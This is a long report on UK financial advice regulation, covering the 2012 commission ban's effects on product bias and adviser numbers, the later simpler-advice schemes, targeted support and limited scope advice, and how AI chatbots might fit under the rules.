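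After the ban, sales of products that had paid high commission fell, and sales of those that had paid little or none rose. Online investment platforms had been changing what people bought for years, but their influence can't fully explain a jump at the moment the rules took effect. Better training is also an unlikely explanation, because advisers had been gradually passing the new exams since before 2010. The fall in biased selling is the best-supported finding about the ban.

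Product prices fell by at least as much as the old commission, and some may have fallen further. Adviser charges did not fall, and for some clients they rose. Europe Economics could not tell whether the total cost of investing had gone up or down. Commission for ongoing service had commonly been 0.5% of the investment a year, while by 2019 the average charge for ongoing advice was 0.8%. Some clients were getting more for it, such as a yearly review, but many were probably paying slightly more than before, through a charge they could now see.

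Many customers did not understand even the visible cost of advice. Sixteen months after the ban, Burns and Clarke (2014), in *Impact of the Retail Distribution Review on consumer interaction*, surveyed 4,059 people with at least £5,000 in savings and investments. Among those who had bought an investment with advice, 29% thought the firm had received commission and another 20% thought nobody had paid anything. Neither could be true if the firm followed the rules.

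Clients who don't know what they pay are unlikely to look for a cheaper adviser. A later FCA survey of firms found that more than 80% of ongoing advice services charged 0.5%, 0.75% or 1% a year, and that the 1% services did not noticeably differ from the 0.5% ones. So the ban did much more to improve the choice of product than the price of advice.

Nobody directly measured whether advice improved. In 2016 the FCA judged 93.1% of the recommendations it checked to be suitable, but it had no equivalent figure from before the ban. The FSA had expected clients to keep their investments longer, because advisers would no longer profit from moving them between products. Data from large insurers, which cover only part of the market, showed little change in how long clients kept their investments, except in pensions, where new rules in 2015 had made withdrawals easier.

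### The 3.5 million

Europe Economics reported "little evidence" that the availability of advice had fallen significantly. A month earlier, Garry Heath, a former head of a trade association for independent advisers, had claimed that the reforms had "divorced" 3.5 million people from advice (International Adviser, *3.5 million consumers now divorced from advice*, 2014).

The number of independent advisers fell from 38,750 in November 2009 to 31,750 in January 2013, according to Panacea Adviser's *Own Goal Leads Up To 20m Consumers Losing Their Adviser* (2014). It reports that Heath multiplied the loss of 7,000 advisers by 500 clients each.

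The figure of 500 clients per adviser looks far too high. Cass Business School expected an adviser to need about 150 clients, according to *Ten things the Cass Business School found out about your sector*, Miller's summary of its study of the reforms. That would reduce the total to 1.05 million. Heath's own figures give a similar result. He said 6 million people had used an independent adviser in the previous five years, and the 7,000 leavers were 18% of advisers, so their share would be about 1.1 million people. Many of those could have moved to another adviser. Heath also blamed the reforms for every departure since 2009, including ordinary retirements.

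The 3.5 million excluded bank customers, whom Heath counted separately at 5.9 million. He had a better case on bank customers. *Five million advised clients orphaned by bank exits study suggests* (Mortgage Solutions, 2014) reported a survey of 1,005 people, which estimated that about 3 million adults had stopped using an adviser in 2013, after 2 million in 2012. The 3 million estimate rests on roughly 60 respondents, and the survey counted accountants and solicitors as advisers. Still, it found that banks had lost the most clients and that the share of people relying on an independent adviser had barely changed.

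Europe Economics and Heath disagreed about the facts less than it seemed, because they were counting different people. Europe Economics separated savers who were not looking for advice, those who thought it too expensive, and those who wanted it but could not find a firm willing to serve them. It considered only the last group a clear gap, and thought that gap was small. In Burns and Clarke's survey, 1% of people who had invested without advice thought an adviser would not be interested in them, while 14% did not want to pay the fee.

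Someone who refuses advice because of its price may be making a sensible choice. She may also be underestimating what the advice is worth, in which case she loses out even if an adviser would have seen her. The FCA took the first view in 2014, writing that for many people the decision not to pay "may be the right one". But Martin Wheatley, then its chief executive, told MPs that some people with smaller portfolios were not getting the service they had before, according to Reichman's *Wheatley*. Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Financial regulator FCA acknowledges advice gap* reported a trade body's survey from December 2013, which found that nearly half of advisers had turned clients away. Europe Economics found that most advisers had room for more clients, which is consistent with the survey if that room was mainly for wealthier clients.

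### Why the advisers left

Before the ban, the FSA conceded that its proposals would drive out many independent advisers. In the UK Parliament's *Retail Distribution Review*, MPs on the Treasury Committee objected that this would reduce choice when people were already saving too little. The number of advisers then fell by almost a quarter in little over a year, but the ban was not the only cause.

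The counts below come from Miller, Financial Reporter's *Bank adviser numbers drop 11%*, an FCA release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Adviser Numbers In Line With Expectations* (2013), and a reply by the FCA (2015) to an information request.

| Date | All advisers | At banks and building societies |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | about 40,000 | 8,658 |
| Summer 2012 (survey estimate) | 35,073 | 6,655 |
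| End of 2012 | 31,132 | 4,810 |
| July 2013 | 32,690 | 4,604 |
| End of 2014 | 30,569 | 3,104 |

The number of advisers fell by nearly 9,000 in 2012. Banks and building societies accounted for about 3,850 of that fall, or 43%. They lost 44% of their advisers, compared with about 16% at other firms.

Banks had several reasons to stop giving advice. They faced fines and compensation bills for bad advice, and advising people with modest savings in branches was expensive. Barclays closed its branch advice business in January 2011, nearly two years before the ban took effect and in the same month that the FSA fined it £7.7 million over the sale of two funds. When HSBC cut jobs in 2013, industry figures blamed the reforms "and other pressures" (Little, 2013, *The End Of Bank Advice*). Europe Economics also attributed the banks' exit to a mix of causes. But banks knew the ban was coming, and it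 took away the commission that had made small customers worth advising.

The loss of branch advice may have mattered more than the departure of independent advisers, because many bank customers had never looked for advice. Europe Economics thought branch advisers had been good at prompting people who were not thinking about investing. But when the FSA sent mystery shoppers to six banks and building societies in 2012, it judged that about a quarter of the shoppers had received poor advice or advice based on too little information. If the other three-quarters of customers gained from branch advice, losing it may well have done more harm than good, but that depends on how much the bad advice cost customers, which the FSA did not measure.

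The industry also lost advisers because of the exams, particularly older ones. In 2010 fewer than half of advisers held a qualification at the new level. By July 2013 97% did, and the rest were recent entrants who still had time to finish. COVER's *FSA reveals 11.5% drop in adviser numbers since 2011* reports that 6% of 1,436 advisers surveyed in the summer of 2012 expected to leave the industry or stop advising. The number of advisers rose by about 1,560 in the first seven months of 2013, which the FCA attributed to advisers coming back. This suggests that some had left only until they passed.

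If the banks would have left anyway, the reforms can account for at most about 5,000 of the 9,000 departures, and that figure includes people who left because of the exams or ordinary retirement as well as the ban. If the reforms drove the banks out, they could account for most of the fall. The evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. Part of the drop could also come from a change in how advisers were counted. The earlier counts are estimates, whereas the 31,132 is the number of people holding a certificate that the new rules required, as Financial Planning Today's *FSA confirms 31,132 advisers now operating post RDR as numbers tumble* explains.

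### The 2020 evaluation

The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), which also covered a later review of access to advice, found that 4.1 million adults had taken regulated advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. The increase is good news, but it cannot show whether access recovered from the ban, because the comparison starts more than four years after the ban took effect.

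The FCA also reported that the number of advisers grew from about 35,000 in 2012 to 36,400 in 2019. The 35,000 appears to be the survey estimate from the summer before the ban, when thousands of advisers were about to leave. The 36,400 comes from firms' regular returns, which produce higher totals than the count of certificate holders. The rise would be 17% if measured from the 31,132 advisers at the end of 2012, but both comparisons mix counting methods.

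About 8.4 million adults with £10,000 or more to invest, 54% of that group, had still received no formal support with their investment decisions in the past year. Of all adults with that much to invest, 37% held all of it in cash. The average advised client had more than £150,000. Among people who had not taken advice, 67% thought they did not need it.

Advice was still too expensive for many people who might have wanted it. Among people without an adviser who were willing to pay for one, most expected to pay no more than £250, however much they had to invest. Firms charged an average initial fee of 2.4% of the amount invested, and told the FCA that the fixed work of taking on a new client cost them about £1,000. At average rates, the tenant in Leeds would pay £960 for advice on her £40,000 pension, plus £320 a year if she remained a client. In 2011, an adviser at her bank might have had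 the same conversation with her without charging a visible fee.

Two in five firms formally required new clients to bring a minimum amount of money, and the rest did not generally serve poorer clients either. The FCA thought uncertainty about the regulatory perimeter and weak competition were holding back cheaper services, rather than the commission ban. Automated advice charged less than half as much a year as traditional advice but had reached only 1.3% of adults.

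The FCA used an example from its consumer research to show what people holding cash were missing. Someone who left £10,000 in cash from 2008 to 2018 would have ended up with £11,720, while someone who invested it would have had £21,905. These amounts imply growth of about 1.6% and 8.2% a year. The FCA called the amounts illustrative and did not name the investment.

An advised client would have kept less. At the average charges the FCA found, 2.4% at the start and 1.9% a year for the adviser and the investments together, the sum would be

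£21,905 × 0.976 × 0.981¹⁰ ≈ £17,650

That cuts the gain over cash from £10,185 to about £5,900. If the original figure already allowed for the investment's own charges, the client would finish with about £19,700 after the adviser's fees. But a firm that charged 2.4% on £10,000 would collect only £240 for work costing £1,000. If it recovered the full £1,000 at the start, the client would finish with about £16,300.

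Returns also depend on the dates chosen. With dividends reinvested, £10,000 in the FTSE All-Share index of UK shares grew to roughly £18,500 over the ten years from the end of 2007, just before the worst of the financial crisis. Over the ten years from the end of 2008, just after the crash, it grew to about £23,800.

Investing still beats cash in each of these versions. Cash did worse than the example suggests, because prices rose by about a quarter over the decade, so £11,720 bought less in 2018 than £10,000 had in 2008. But comparing investing with cash doesn't show how much people gained from advice, because some would have bought a cheap index fund without an adviser. Advice accounts for the whole gain only for people who would otherwise have stayed in cash, like the anxious savers in Gennaioli and colleagues' model. The FCA found that advised people held more of their money in investments,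 but warned that this did not prove the advice had caused it.

### Where the market stands now

In February 2026, 31,165 people were giving personal recommendations on retail investments, according to the FCA (2026). That is 33 more than at the end of 2012, although the adult population has grown by nearly a tenth. Other official counts are higher because they define an adviser differently. Financial Planning Today's *Advice firm revenue rises to £6.5bn but adviser numbers fall* reported 37,517 for 2025 from firms' returns, a series that had fallen slightly since 2023. Neither count shows the collapse that critics predicted or the profession growing to meet unmet need.

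Even so, the number of people taking advice rose from 4.1 million in the 2020 survey to 4.6 million in 2024. Part of the rise since 2017 probably comes from the pension reforms of 2015, which let people draw their savings however they like from the age of 55 and gave many more of them a difficult decision. The FCA found in 2025 that retirement was the main objective of 69% of advice firms' clients.

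Advisers replaced commission with percentage fees and kept serving fairly wealthy people, so their business otherwise changed little. The Cass study expected an adviser to have 150 clients, each with £150,000 and bringing in £1,500 a year. In 2025 advisers still had 150 clients, each bringing in £2,000, which was worth slightly less than the earlier £1,500 because prices had risen by roughly 40%.

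### Bans and duties in other countries

The Netherlands banned commission on 1 January 2013, a day after the UK. The Dutch ban also covered mortgages and life insurance, and the government extended it to investment services in 2014. According to Oxera (2015), the Dutch regulator planned to wait until 2017 to assess the results. An evaluation for the finance ministry later concluded that advice had become less driven by sales, though some consumers were reluctant to pay a visible fee. In early 2020, the FCA found confident Dutch investors who often managed without advisers, and less harm from a lack of access to advice. Most Dutch employees also belong to a workplace pension that makes the main decisions for them, so the Dutch had less to lose from a shortage of advice than British savers did.

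Australia introduced similar reforms in stages, so their effects are easier to separate than Britain's. Its ban on commission for new investment advice became compulsory in July 2013, along with a duty to act in the client's best interests, but stricter qualifications did not begin until 2019. Australia still had more than 25,000 advisers in 2018, but only about 16,000 by 2023. The timing suggests that the stricter qualifications did more than the ban to drive advisers out. But a public inquiry into misconduct also reported in 2019, and the big banks sold or closed their advice businesses around then, so, as in Britain, the banks' exit makes the effect of the rules harder to isolate. The ban was also weaker at first, because advisers could keep commission on old investments until 2021, and they can still receive it on life insurance.

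The best-designed study examines a legal duty in the United States rather than a ban. Courts in some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interests first. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares brokers' sales of deferred annuities, a type of retirement investment, in neighbouring counties on either side of state borders, where customers and economic conditions are similar but the law differs. Investors' risk-adjusted returns were about a quarter of a percentage point higher where the duty applied.

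The study also tested two explanations for the effect. A duty could raise the average quality of advice by pushing some advisers out of the market, or by making bad recommendations riskier for those who remain. The tests supported the second explanation, so a stricter standard can work without shrinking the market. However, the data cover only people who bought an annuity and include no one who went without advice. The duty is also milder than the British reforms, since brokers under it can still take commission.

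The European Union decided against a full ban. A directive that took effect in 2018 stops advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commission, but other advisers can still keep it under certain conditions. In early 2023 Mairead McGuinness, then the EU's commissioner for financial services, considered extending the ban to all advisers, citing evidence that products paying commission cost investors about 35% more. Banks, insurers and several governments, including Germany's, replied that small savers would lose access to advice, and pointed to the UK as an example. The European Commission then proposed to ban commission only on sales made without advice. In 2024 the European Parliament and the member states each removed that narrower ban from their versions of the law.

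The British evidence gives opponents of the ban less support than they claimed. It makes a loss of access to advice plausible, especially for bank customers, but nobody has shown how large the loss was or how much of it the ban caused. The evidence that commission biases recommendations is stronger. A government could still reasonably refuse a ban if its citizens mostly get advice from banks, as many Europeans do, because Britain lost the most advisers at banks.

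### What a before-and-after record can prove

Product sales suited a comparison over time, which works best when the outcome changes suddenly and other causes change slowly. Firms had records of what they sold in the months before and after the deadline, and nothing else that happened that winter would have moved customers so abruptly out of products that paid high commission.

The ban's effect on access to advice is hard to isolate because advisers left over several years, partly in anticipation of the rules, and other influences on access changed at the same time. Share prices rose by 13.9% in 2013 and savings accounts paid very little, so Burns and Clarke warned that people could have become keener to invest for reasons unrelated to the reforms. Growth in the market could therefore hide the loss of advisers by some customers.

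Baseline data is also missing. The FCA told a member of the public in 2015 that it held no adviser counts of this kind from before the rules, and its regular survey of consumers began only in the winter of 2016–17. McCourt also found source data lacking when trying to assess the reforms in a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. Wheatley said the regulator's difficulty was having to measure "something consumers are not doing", according to Reichman in *FCA 'still struggling' to gauge true effects of advice gap*.

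The FSA could have surveyed the same savers in 2011 and 2014 to find out who lost an adviser and what they did next. It could also have introduced the exams a few years before the ban to see how many advisers each change drove out. Neither step would have shown how much the advice had been worth to the people who lost it, which the calculation in the previous section needs. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who got advice with similar people who did not. The American economists made this kind of comparison between border counties to answer a different question.

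The FCA is better prepared to evaluate its next change, targeted support. It finished the fieldwork for its 2024 survey nearly two years before targeted support began, so evaluators will know how many people had help beforehand. But many people began asking AI systems about their money in those two years. If fewer savers are keeping their money in cash by 2028, the FCA will have to work out whether they invested because of targeted support or because of a chatbot.

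## UK attempts at simpler, cheaper advice, 2005 to 2026

While the UK raised the standard of full financial advice, it also tried to persuade firms to sell a cheaper alternative. Regulators made four attempts between 2005 and 2022, and few firms took up any of them. Several of the country's largest banks and insurers have signed up for the fifth, targeted support, since it began in April 2026. Automated advice developed alongside these schemes, under the ordinary rules, and also stayed small.

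### Basic advice, 2005

In 2002 Ron Sandler, a former chief executive of the insurance market Lloyd's of London, reviewed the savings industry for the Treasury. He thought advice was expensive partly because the products were complicated. If the government made some products simple, cheap and fairly safe, he argued, firms could sell them with far fewer checks.

The government then created a range of "stakeholder" products, including a savings account, a pension and an investment fund that could hold only part of its money in shares. It capped charges on the investments at 1.5% a year for the first ten years and 1% after that. From April 2005 authorised firms could sell the range through "basic advice", in which a member of staff asked scripted questions about the customer's finances and goals, then recommended a stakeholder product or nothing. The staff member did not need an adviser's qualification,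 and the firm did not have to consider products outside its stakeholder range.

Few firms offered it, mainly because the cap left so little to pay for the conversation. A customer saving £50 a month would have paid in £3,000 over five years. Ignoring investment growth, a 1.5% charge would have raised about £115 in that time, which also had to cover the cost of running the investment. Commission on a lump sum in an ordinary fund was far higher.

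The FSA kept basic advice in the 2012 reforms and exempted it from the commission ban and the new qualifications, so a bank could have continued to serve small savers with cheaper staff and commission. The banks closed their branch advice businesses anyway, which suggests that high standards were not the only reason small customers were unprofitable.

### Guidance in place of new rules, 2012 to 2017

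In March 2012, nine months before the ban, the FSA published guidance on simplified advice, which is regulated advice limited to a narrow need or a short product list, with fewer checks than full advice. For example, an adviser could help a customer invest £15,000 without reviewing their mortgage and pension, as long as the customer understood the limits of the service. The guidance did not relax any rules. The recommendation still had to be suitable, the adviser still needed the higher qualification, and from that December the customer had to agree a fee. The guidance described what firms were already allowed to do, and few of them offered the service.

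The Treasury and the FCA tried again with the Financial Advice Market Review, which reported in March 2016 and made 28 recommendations. It led to the narrower perimeter that now applies to authorised firms, and to an FCA team set up to help companies build automated services. Savers gained the right to take £500 tax-free from a pension, up to three times, to pay for advice.

Firms had asked the review for a "long-stop", a final deadline for complaints about old advice. Customers normally have six years to complain, but those who discover a problem later get three years from the discovery, so an adviser can face a complaint about decades-old advice. The review rejected the long-stop because a bad pension recommendation may do no visible harm until the client retires.

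In September 2017 the FCA published the guidance that the review had asked for, on what it now called streamlined advice. The service was much the same as in 2012, and so was firms' response. When the FCA consulted on the subject again in March 2026, it said that firms could already give simplified advice but not many did, according to Newswav's *Measures to help close financial advice gap proposed by regulator*.

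### Automated advice before chatbots

The first automated services, often called robo-advisers, used a fixed questionnaire and a formula, not language models. Customers answered questions online about their goals and attitude to risk, and the formula assigned each of them to one of perhaps five or ten portfolios. Nutmeg, the best known in the UK, opened in 2012. Most of these companies managed customers' money rather than advising them, but they had to meet a similar standard of suitability.

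In 2018 the FCA reviewed ten firms offering automated investment services and found that many explained their fees poorly and collected too little information to know whether an investment suited the customer.

Automated advice has low fees, but the share of adults using it rose only from 1.3% in the 2020 evaluation to 1.5% in the 2024 survey, an increase of roughly 100,000 people.

Software made each recommendation cheap to produce, but attracting customers was still expensive. A firm that charges 0.75% a year earns £75 a year from a typical customer who invests £10,000. If it spent £200 on advertising to attract her, it would need almost three years to recover the advertising cost alone. UBS closed its British service in 2018 and Investec followed in 2019, each within about two years of launching. Nutmeg had never made an annual profit when JPMorgan Chase bought it in 2021. Vanguard, the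 American fund manager, already had many British customers when it opened a low-cost advice service with human planners in 2021, but it closed the service two years later.

### Core investment advice, 2022

In November 2022 the FCA proposed "core investment advice", a scheme for people with too much of their money in cash. The FCA estimated that 4.2 million people held more than £10,000 in cash and were open to investing some of it. Firms would be able to recommend mainstream funds within a stocks and shares ISA, a tax-free investment account, up to the yearly limit of £20,000. They would ask fewer questions, their advisers could hold a lower qualification, and customers could pay in instalments.

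Firms replied that the service would not be profitable, which is plausible given the figures in the 2020 evaluation. At the average initial fee, a customer investing the scheme's maximum of £20,000 would pay £480, while taking on a client cost about £1,000. The lighter process would have had to cut that cost by more than half for firms to break even on these customers. The FCA dropped the proposal in December 2023 and published the first outline of targeted support the same month.

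### Did liability keep firms away?

Firms have given the same explanation for most of these failures. A lighter process reduces what they can charge, but a customer who loses money can still take them to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award more than £400,000. The ombudsman takes the FCA's rules into account but decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, so a firm could follow a light set of rules and still lose.

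A client with £10,000 pays £240 at the average rate. If a simpler process costs the firm £150, it has £90 left. If one client in a hundred later wins a complaint that costs the firm £5,000, complaints cost it an average of £50 a client and it keeps £40. If two in a hundred do, it loses an average of £10 a client. Even a complaint that the firm wins can be expensive, because in 2025 the ombudsman charged £650 for most cases beyond a firm's first few, about what the firm has left from seven such clients before complaints.

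Simple sales had also gone badly for banks before. Payment protection insurance (PPI) was supposed to cover borrowers' repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs, and banks sold millions of policies, many to people who could never have claimed. The banks argued that they owed compensation only where they had broken a specific rule, but in 2011 the High Court held that the FSA and the ombudsman could also apply the regulator's broad principles, such as treating customers fairly. Compensation eventually passed £38 billion. After that, banks had good reason to doubt that following a short list of rules would protect them.

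Other evidence counts against the liability explanation. If advice costs the £1,000 that firms reported, an adviser loses £760 on the client with £10,000 even if nobody complains. Fear of complaints probably accounts for part of the £1,000, since advisers write long reports partly to defend themselves later, but nobody has measured how much. Complaints about independent advisers were also rare, at about 1% of the ombudsman's new cases in the mid-2010s, although PPI complaints had inflated the total. Firms that want less liability also have an interest in blaming it for the problem.

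Weak demand also explains some of the failures. Pension Wise is free and sells nothing, so neither price nor distrust of salesmen should put people off. Yet in trials that the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, reported in 2020, only about 3% of savers attended an appointment after contacting their pension provider in the usual way. Even when the provider explained the service and offered to book the appointment, only about 11% attended.

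The early schemes seem to have failed mainly because they brought in too little revenue, with liability making a poor business worse. Removing the liability alone would probably not have saved them.

### How targeted support works

Targeted support changes the process more than the earlier schemes did. Those schemes shortened the assessment of each customer. With targeted support, a firm assesses a type of customer once, in advance, and then works out which customers fit it.

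The firm starts with a situation, meaning a financial need or goal that some of its customers share. It then defines a segment, a group of people in that situation, using "including" characteristics that bring a person into the group and "excluding" characteristics that keep them out. For each segment, the firm writes a ready-made suggestion, which may be to buy a product, to use a product the person already has differently, or to do nothing.

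A segment can be too broad for any single suggestion to suit everyone in it, or it can be too detailed. The FCA forbids segments as detailed as an adviser's comprehensive look at one person's circumstances, since the firm would then in effect be giving individual advice. It accepts that firms will draw this line in different places.

Suppose the tenant in Leeds starts taking £400 a month from her £40,000 pension. If the fund grows by 4% a year after charges, the money will run out in about ten years, when she is 68. Her pension provider can see the withdrawals. It might define a segment like this:

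- **Situation:** customers under 67 who take more than 10% of their pension each year and want it to last for the rest of their lives.
- **Including characteristics:** no other private pension, and little in savings.
- **Excluding characteristics:** rent or debt arrears, or an illness likely to shorten the customer's life.

The provider can contact her before she asks if it has reasonable grounds to think she is in the situation. It asks a few questions to check the characteristics it can't see. If she fits, it suggests cutting her withdrawals to 6% of the pot a year, or £200 a month, which would make the money last about 27 years, until she is 85. It must label the service as targeted support, list the characteristics that put her in the segment, and explain that it designed the suggestion for the segment and not for her.

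The suggestion must suit people in the segment, which the firm judges when it writes the suggestion. The firm does not have to assess her individually, but it must withhold the suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, something that indicates it may not suit her. If she mentions during the call that she is using the £400 to pay off rent arrears, the firm cannot ignore this. Twelve of the firms and groups that responded to the FCA's consultation objected that taking account of such remarks would be very difficult, and that they would end up giving individual advice. Fourteen thought the rule might push firms towards digital services, where customers have fewer chances to volunteer information.

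The FCA's "better position" guidance, which it wrote to stop firms from using the service simply to promote products, is not a binding test. It would be hard to apply here anyway, because the tenant would have a pension at 80 but lose £200 a month now, and only she knows what that money pays for.

A ready-made suggestion has the same content as a personal recommendation. The FCA deliberately defined it as help that would otherwise count as one, so without the new regime the provider would have to give full advice to make it. A regulated adviser would have to ask about much more before giving the same answer. The adviser might learn that a customer's withdrawals reduce her means-tested benefits, or that she plans to live off the pension only until her state pension starts at 67, in which case spending it quickly could be sensible. The provider may make reasonable assumptions about such things,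 but not if the suitability of the suggestion depends on those assumptions.

The FCA excluded some decisions from the regime because they depend too heavily on the individual. A firm may suggest that a customer buy an annuity, which turns savings into a guaranteed income, and may suggest features such as payments that rise with prices. It cannot recommend a particular annuity or quote a price, because the purchase usually can't be undone. It must point the customer to the comparison tool run by MoneyHelper, the government-backed guidance service. Firms also cannot suggest merging several pensions into one, or recommend investments that the FCA restricts because of their risk. Twenty-seven respondents opposed the ban on suggesting mergers, many arguing that people with several small pensions need the help.

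Customers may find it harder to see how the firm benefits. The FCA bans commission on targeted support, except for fees from annuity brokers, but a firm can suggest only its own products if it says so. The FCA also dropped a proposed rule that firms must make sure customers understand how the firm is paid. Nearly half of advised investors got this wrong in Burns and Clarke's survey after the earlier commission ban, so dropping the rule could matter.

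### Nineteen firms and their customers

The Treasury made targeted support a separate regulated activity, so even a bank that already holds an FCA licence needs a further permission to offer it. The FCA opened applications for that permission in March 2026.

Seven firms had applied for targeted support authorisation by 26 March (Professional Adviser, *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation*, 2026). By the start of July there were 13 applicants, and the FCA had authorised seven firms: Aviva, Legal & General, Monzo, Quilter, Royal London, Vanguard and Zopa Bank. Barclays received permission in September and planned a "carefully controlled rollout" (Professional Adviser, *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation*, 2026). NatWest followed in November (Professional Adviser, *NatWest gets targeted support regulatory approval*, 2026). By 2 December, 19 firms had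 permission (Wraight, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, 2026).

The nineteen firms are a small share of the thousands in the market, but they have tens of millions of customers between them. They already run these customers' pensions and current accounts, so they avoid the advertising costs that caused the robo-advisers to fail. Small advice firms have mostly stayed away, and a service designed for large groups of existing customers offers them little.

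The FCA estimates that at least 18 million people "could be offered" targeted support within a decade, but far fewer might act on it. If people responded at the rates seen in the Pension Wise trials, between about 540,000 and 2 million would act. The comparison is loose, since reading a suggestion in a banking app takes less effort than attending an appointment. Even 2 million would be a large addition to the 4.6 million who had regulated advice in 2024.

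Permission means only that a firm may offer the service. The FCA plans to review the regime by March 2028, looking at how many firms offer the service, how many customers use it and what kinds of action firms suggest. It "may" look at whether customers end up better off, but only after that review.

Clearer rules on liability probably helped attract these firms. In December 2025 the FCA and the ombudsman published a joint statement on how the ombudsman would treat complaints. Pensions Age's *FCA and FOS clarify complaints handling for targeted support* reported that the statement described targeted support as a one-off service and confirmed that firms have to judge suitability when they write a suggestion for a segment, with no continuing duty afterwards. None of the earlier schemes had drawn in so many large firms so quickly. But targeted support also gave firms a cheaper process and let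 them approach customers first, so it's unclear how much the statement contributed to its early success.

### Advice on a single decision, from 2027

Targeted support cannot help people whose questions depend on their particular circumstances. For them, the FCA has revived the 2012 idea under the name "limited scope advice". Its consultation ran from March to May 2026 and aimed to reduce the "actual and perceived" burden of the advice rules, according to Linklaters' *FCA outlines its plans to help people get more financial advice*. "Perceived" is apt because firms had been allowed to give this kind of advice for years.

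Under the final rules, which take effect in June 2027, the firm asks only for information relevant to the one decision and doesn't need elaborate questionnaires to measure the customer's attitude to risk. If a product is designed for beginners, the firm may not need to test whether the customer has experience of it, and the written report can be short.

| Service | What the firm considers | Whom the answer must suit |
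|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Whatever it chooses, without recommending a product | No suitability test, because there is no recommendation |
| Targeted support | The characteristics that define a segment | People in the segment |
| Limited scope advice | Circumstances relevant to one decision | The individual, on that decision |
| Full advice | The customer's finances and goals as a whole | The individual |

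This time the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service dealt with liability directly. In their *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, they said that if a firm has explained the limits of the service clearly and followed the FCA's rules, its approach would "generally not be regarded as unfair and unreasonable". The FCA will also publish case studies, and the ombudsman may ask for the FCA's view when a complaint depends on a rule that could affect many customers.

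This falls short of a guarantee, since the ombudsman still decides each case independently. Flexible rules can also make its decisions harder to predict. The ombudsman warned in June that relying on high-level standards would make it harder to stay consistent, and that firms would need clear guidance from the FCA (Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS responds to FCA CP26/10* (2026)). Firms have asked for both fewer detailed rules and more certainty about complaints, and these requests are in tension.

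The government is also changing the ombudsman's powers. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that a firm that followed the relevant FCA rules should count as having acted fairly. It also proposed a ten-year limit on complaints, close to the long-stop that the 2016 review rejected. The Treasury settled its final policy in March 2026, according to Freshfields' *FCA / FOS Reforms*. An amended "fair and reasonable" test came into force on 1 October (TLT's *FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process*).

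The FCA expects the new advice rules to bring more help to "hundreds of thousands" of people (*Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions*, FCA, 2026). If each of the 31,000 advisers it regulates took on ten such clients a year, they would reach 310,000 people. That is plausible but tiny beside the 23 million people the FCA counts as underserved. The likely providers are again large firms. On the day the rules came out, the wealth managers 7IM and St James's Place were considering a service, while smaller independent firms were staying away (*Big players eye limited scope advice as IFAs bow out*, Professional Adviser, 2026).

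The smaller firms' decision is not surprising. A shorter process might well pay for itself on a pension like the tenant's, but a client with £10,000 would still bring in very little revenue.

### A lighter regime for AI advice

AI removes most of the cost that made small clients unprofitable, because a conversation that takes an adviser several hours costs a software company very little. The robo-advisers also had low costs, but they failed because they couldn't find customers cheaply. General-purpose AI systems already have the customers, so AI advice hardly needs a lighter regime to get started.

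A regulator would instead have to persuade AI companies to accept regulation. Basic advice and its successors offered firms permission to do something they could not otherwise do, or thought they couldn't. A company whose chatbot already answers pension questions without authorisation would gain much less from a permission that exposed it to the ombudsman. Unless the rules also apply to companies that don't volunteer, a lighter regime could end up governing the banks' chatbots while most people use unregulated ones.

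Targeted support is also an awkward fit for chatbots. Eight respondents told the FCA that AI's ability to personalise is in tension with a regime built on groups, and the FCA replied that its rules were flexible enough. The tenant might tell a chatbot about her rent arrears, her cough and her plans for the next ten years before it has asked her anything. The firm must take these details into account when they indicate that a suggestion may be unsuitable. It has much less freedom to use them to improve the suggestion, because a segment detailed enough to reflect them all could break the limit on detail.

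Firms can use AI within that limit. The savings app Plum received permission to offer targeted support in October 2026 and plans to be among the first to deliver it through AI, according to Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026). An AI system can sort people into segments and explain the suggestion in plain language. If it tailored the suggestion to the person, it would have to meet the standard for limited scope advice, and the firm would be responsible for the suitability of each recommendation.

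Liability for those answers would differ from an adviser's because a human adviser's mistake usually affects a few dozen clients at most, while a fault in one AI system could affect everyone who asked a similar question, more like PPI. If a million people used a service and 1% of them lost £2,500 each, the firm would face claims of £25 million, possibly all at once. Firms will want to know before they launch whether following the rules protects them from such claims, and customers will want to know that they would still be compensated.

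Targeted support would also make it unusually easy to test whether cheap help works. A provider could send its suggestion to a random half of a customer segment and compare withdrawals, savings and complaints in the two halves after a year. The half without the suggestion would show what people do without help, which no British evaluation has yet measured. The FCA could ask for such trials now, while most firms do not yet offer the service widely.

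## Lower-grade human help compared with no help

British evaluators have never measured what cheap advice is worth to people who would otherwise have none. Researchers elsewhere have come closer by studying salespeople who recommend investments, nurses who do doctors' work and court helpers without law degrees. But many of these studies compared the help with a professional's, or with another kind of cheap help, rather than with no help, so each result depends heavily on the comparison.

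### Brokers in an Oregon pension plan

In 1996 Oregon's public universities began offering staff a retirement plan in which each employee picked a company to invest the money. Until October 2007 employees could choose from four companies, only one of which offered continuing face-to-face advice from brokers, who recommend investments and earn money from selling them. From November 2007 new employees could choose from two companies, neither of which offered that service. If an employee didn't choose an investment, one company put the money into a money market fund, which is close to cash, and the other put it into a target-date fund, which holds mostly shares while the saver is young and moves into bonds as retirement approaches.

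Chalmers and Reuter (2018), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, used this change to estimate how broker clients would have invested without a broker. Employees who had chosen not to use a broker were a poor comparison group because they tended to be older, better paid and better educated. So they built a statistical model to predict who would choose a broker, based on choices made while brokers were available. Of the quarter of employees with the highest predicted probability of choosing a broker, 39.2% did so, compared with 14.8% of the quarter with the lowest. They then applied the model to people who joined after the brokers had gone. Of those most likely to have wanted a broker, 47.5% put their money in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% of those least likely.

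It therefore looks like many broker clients would have chosen the target-date fund if they had not had a broker. The prediction is rough, since most people in the top quarter did not pick a broker even when they could.

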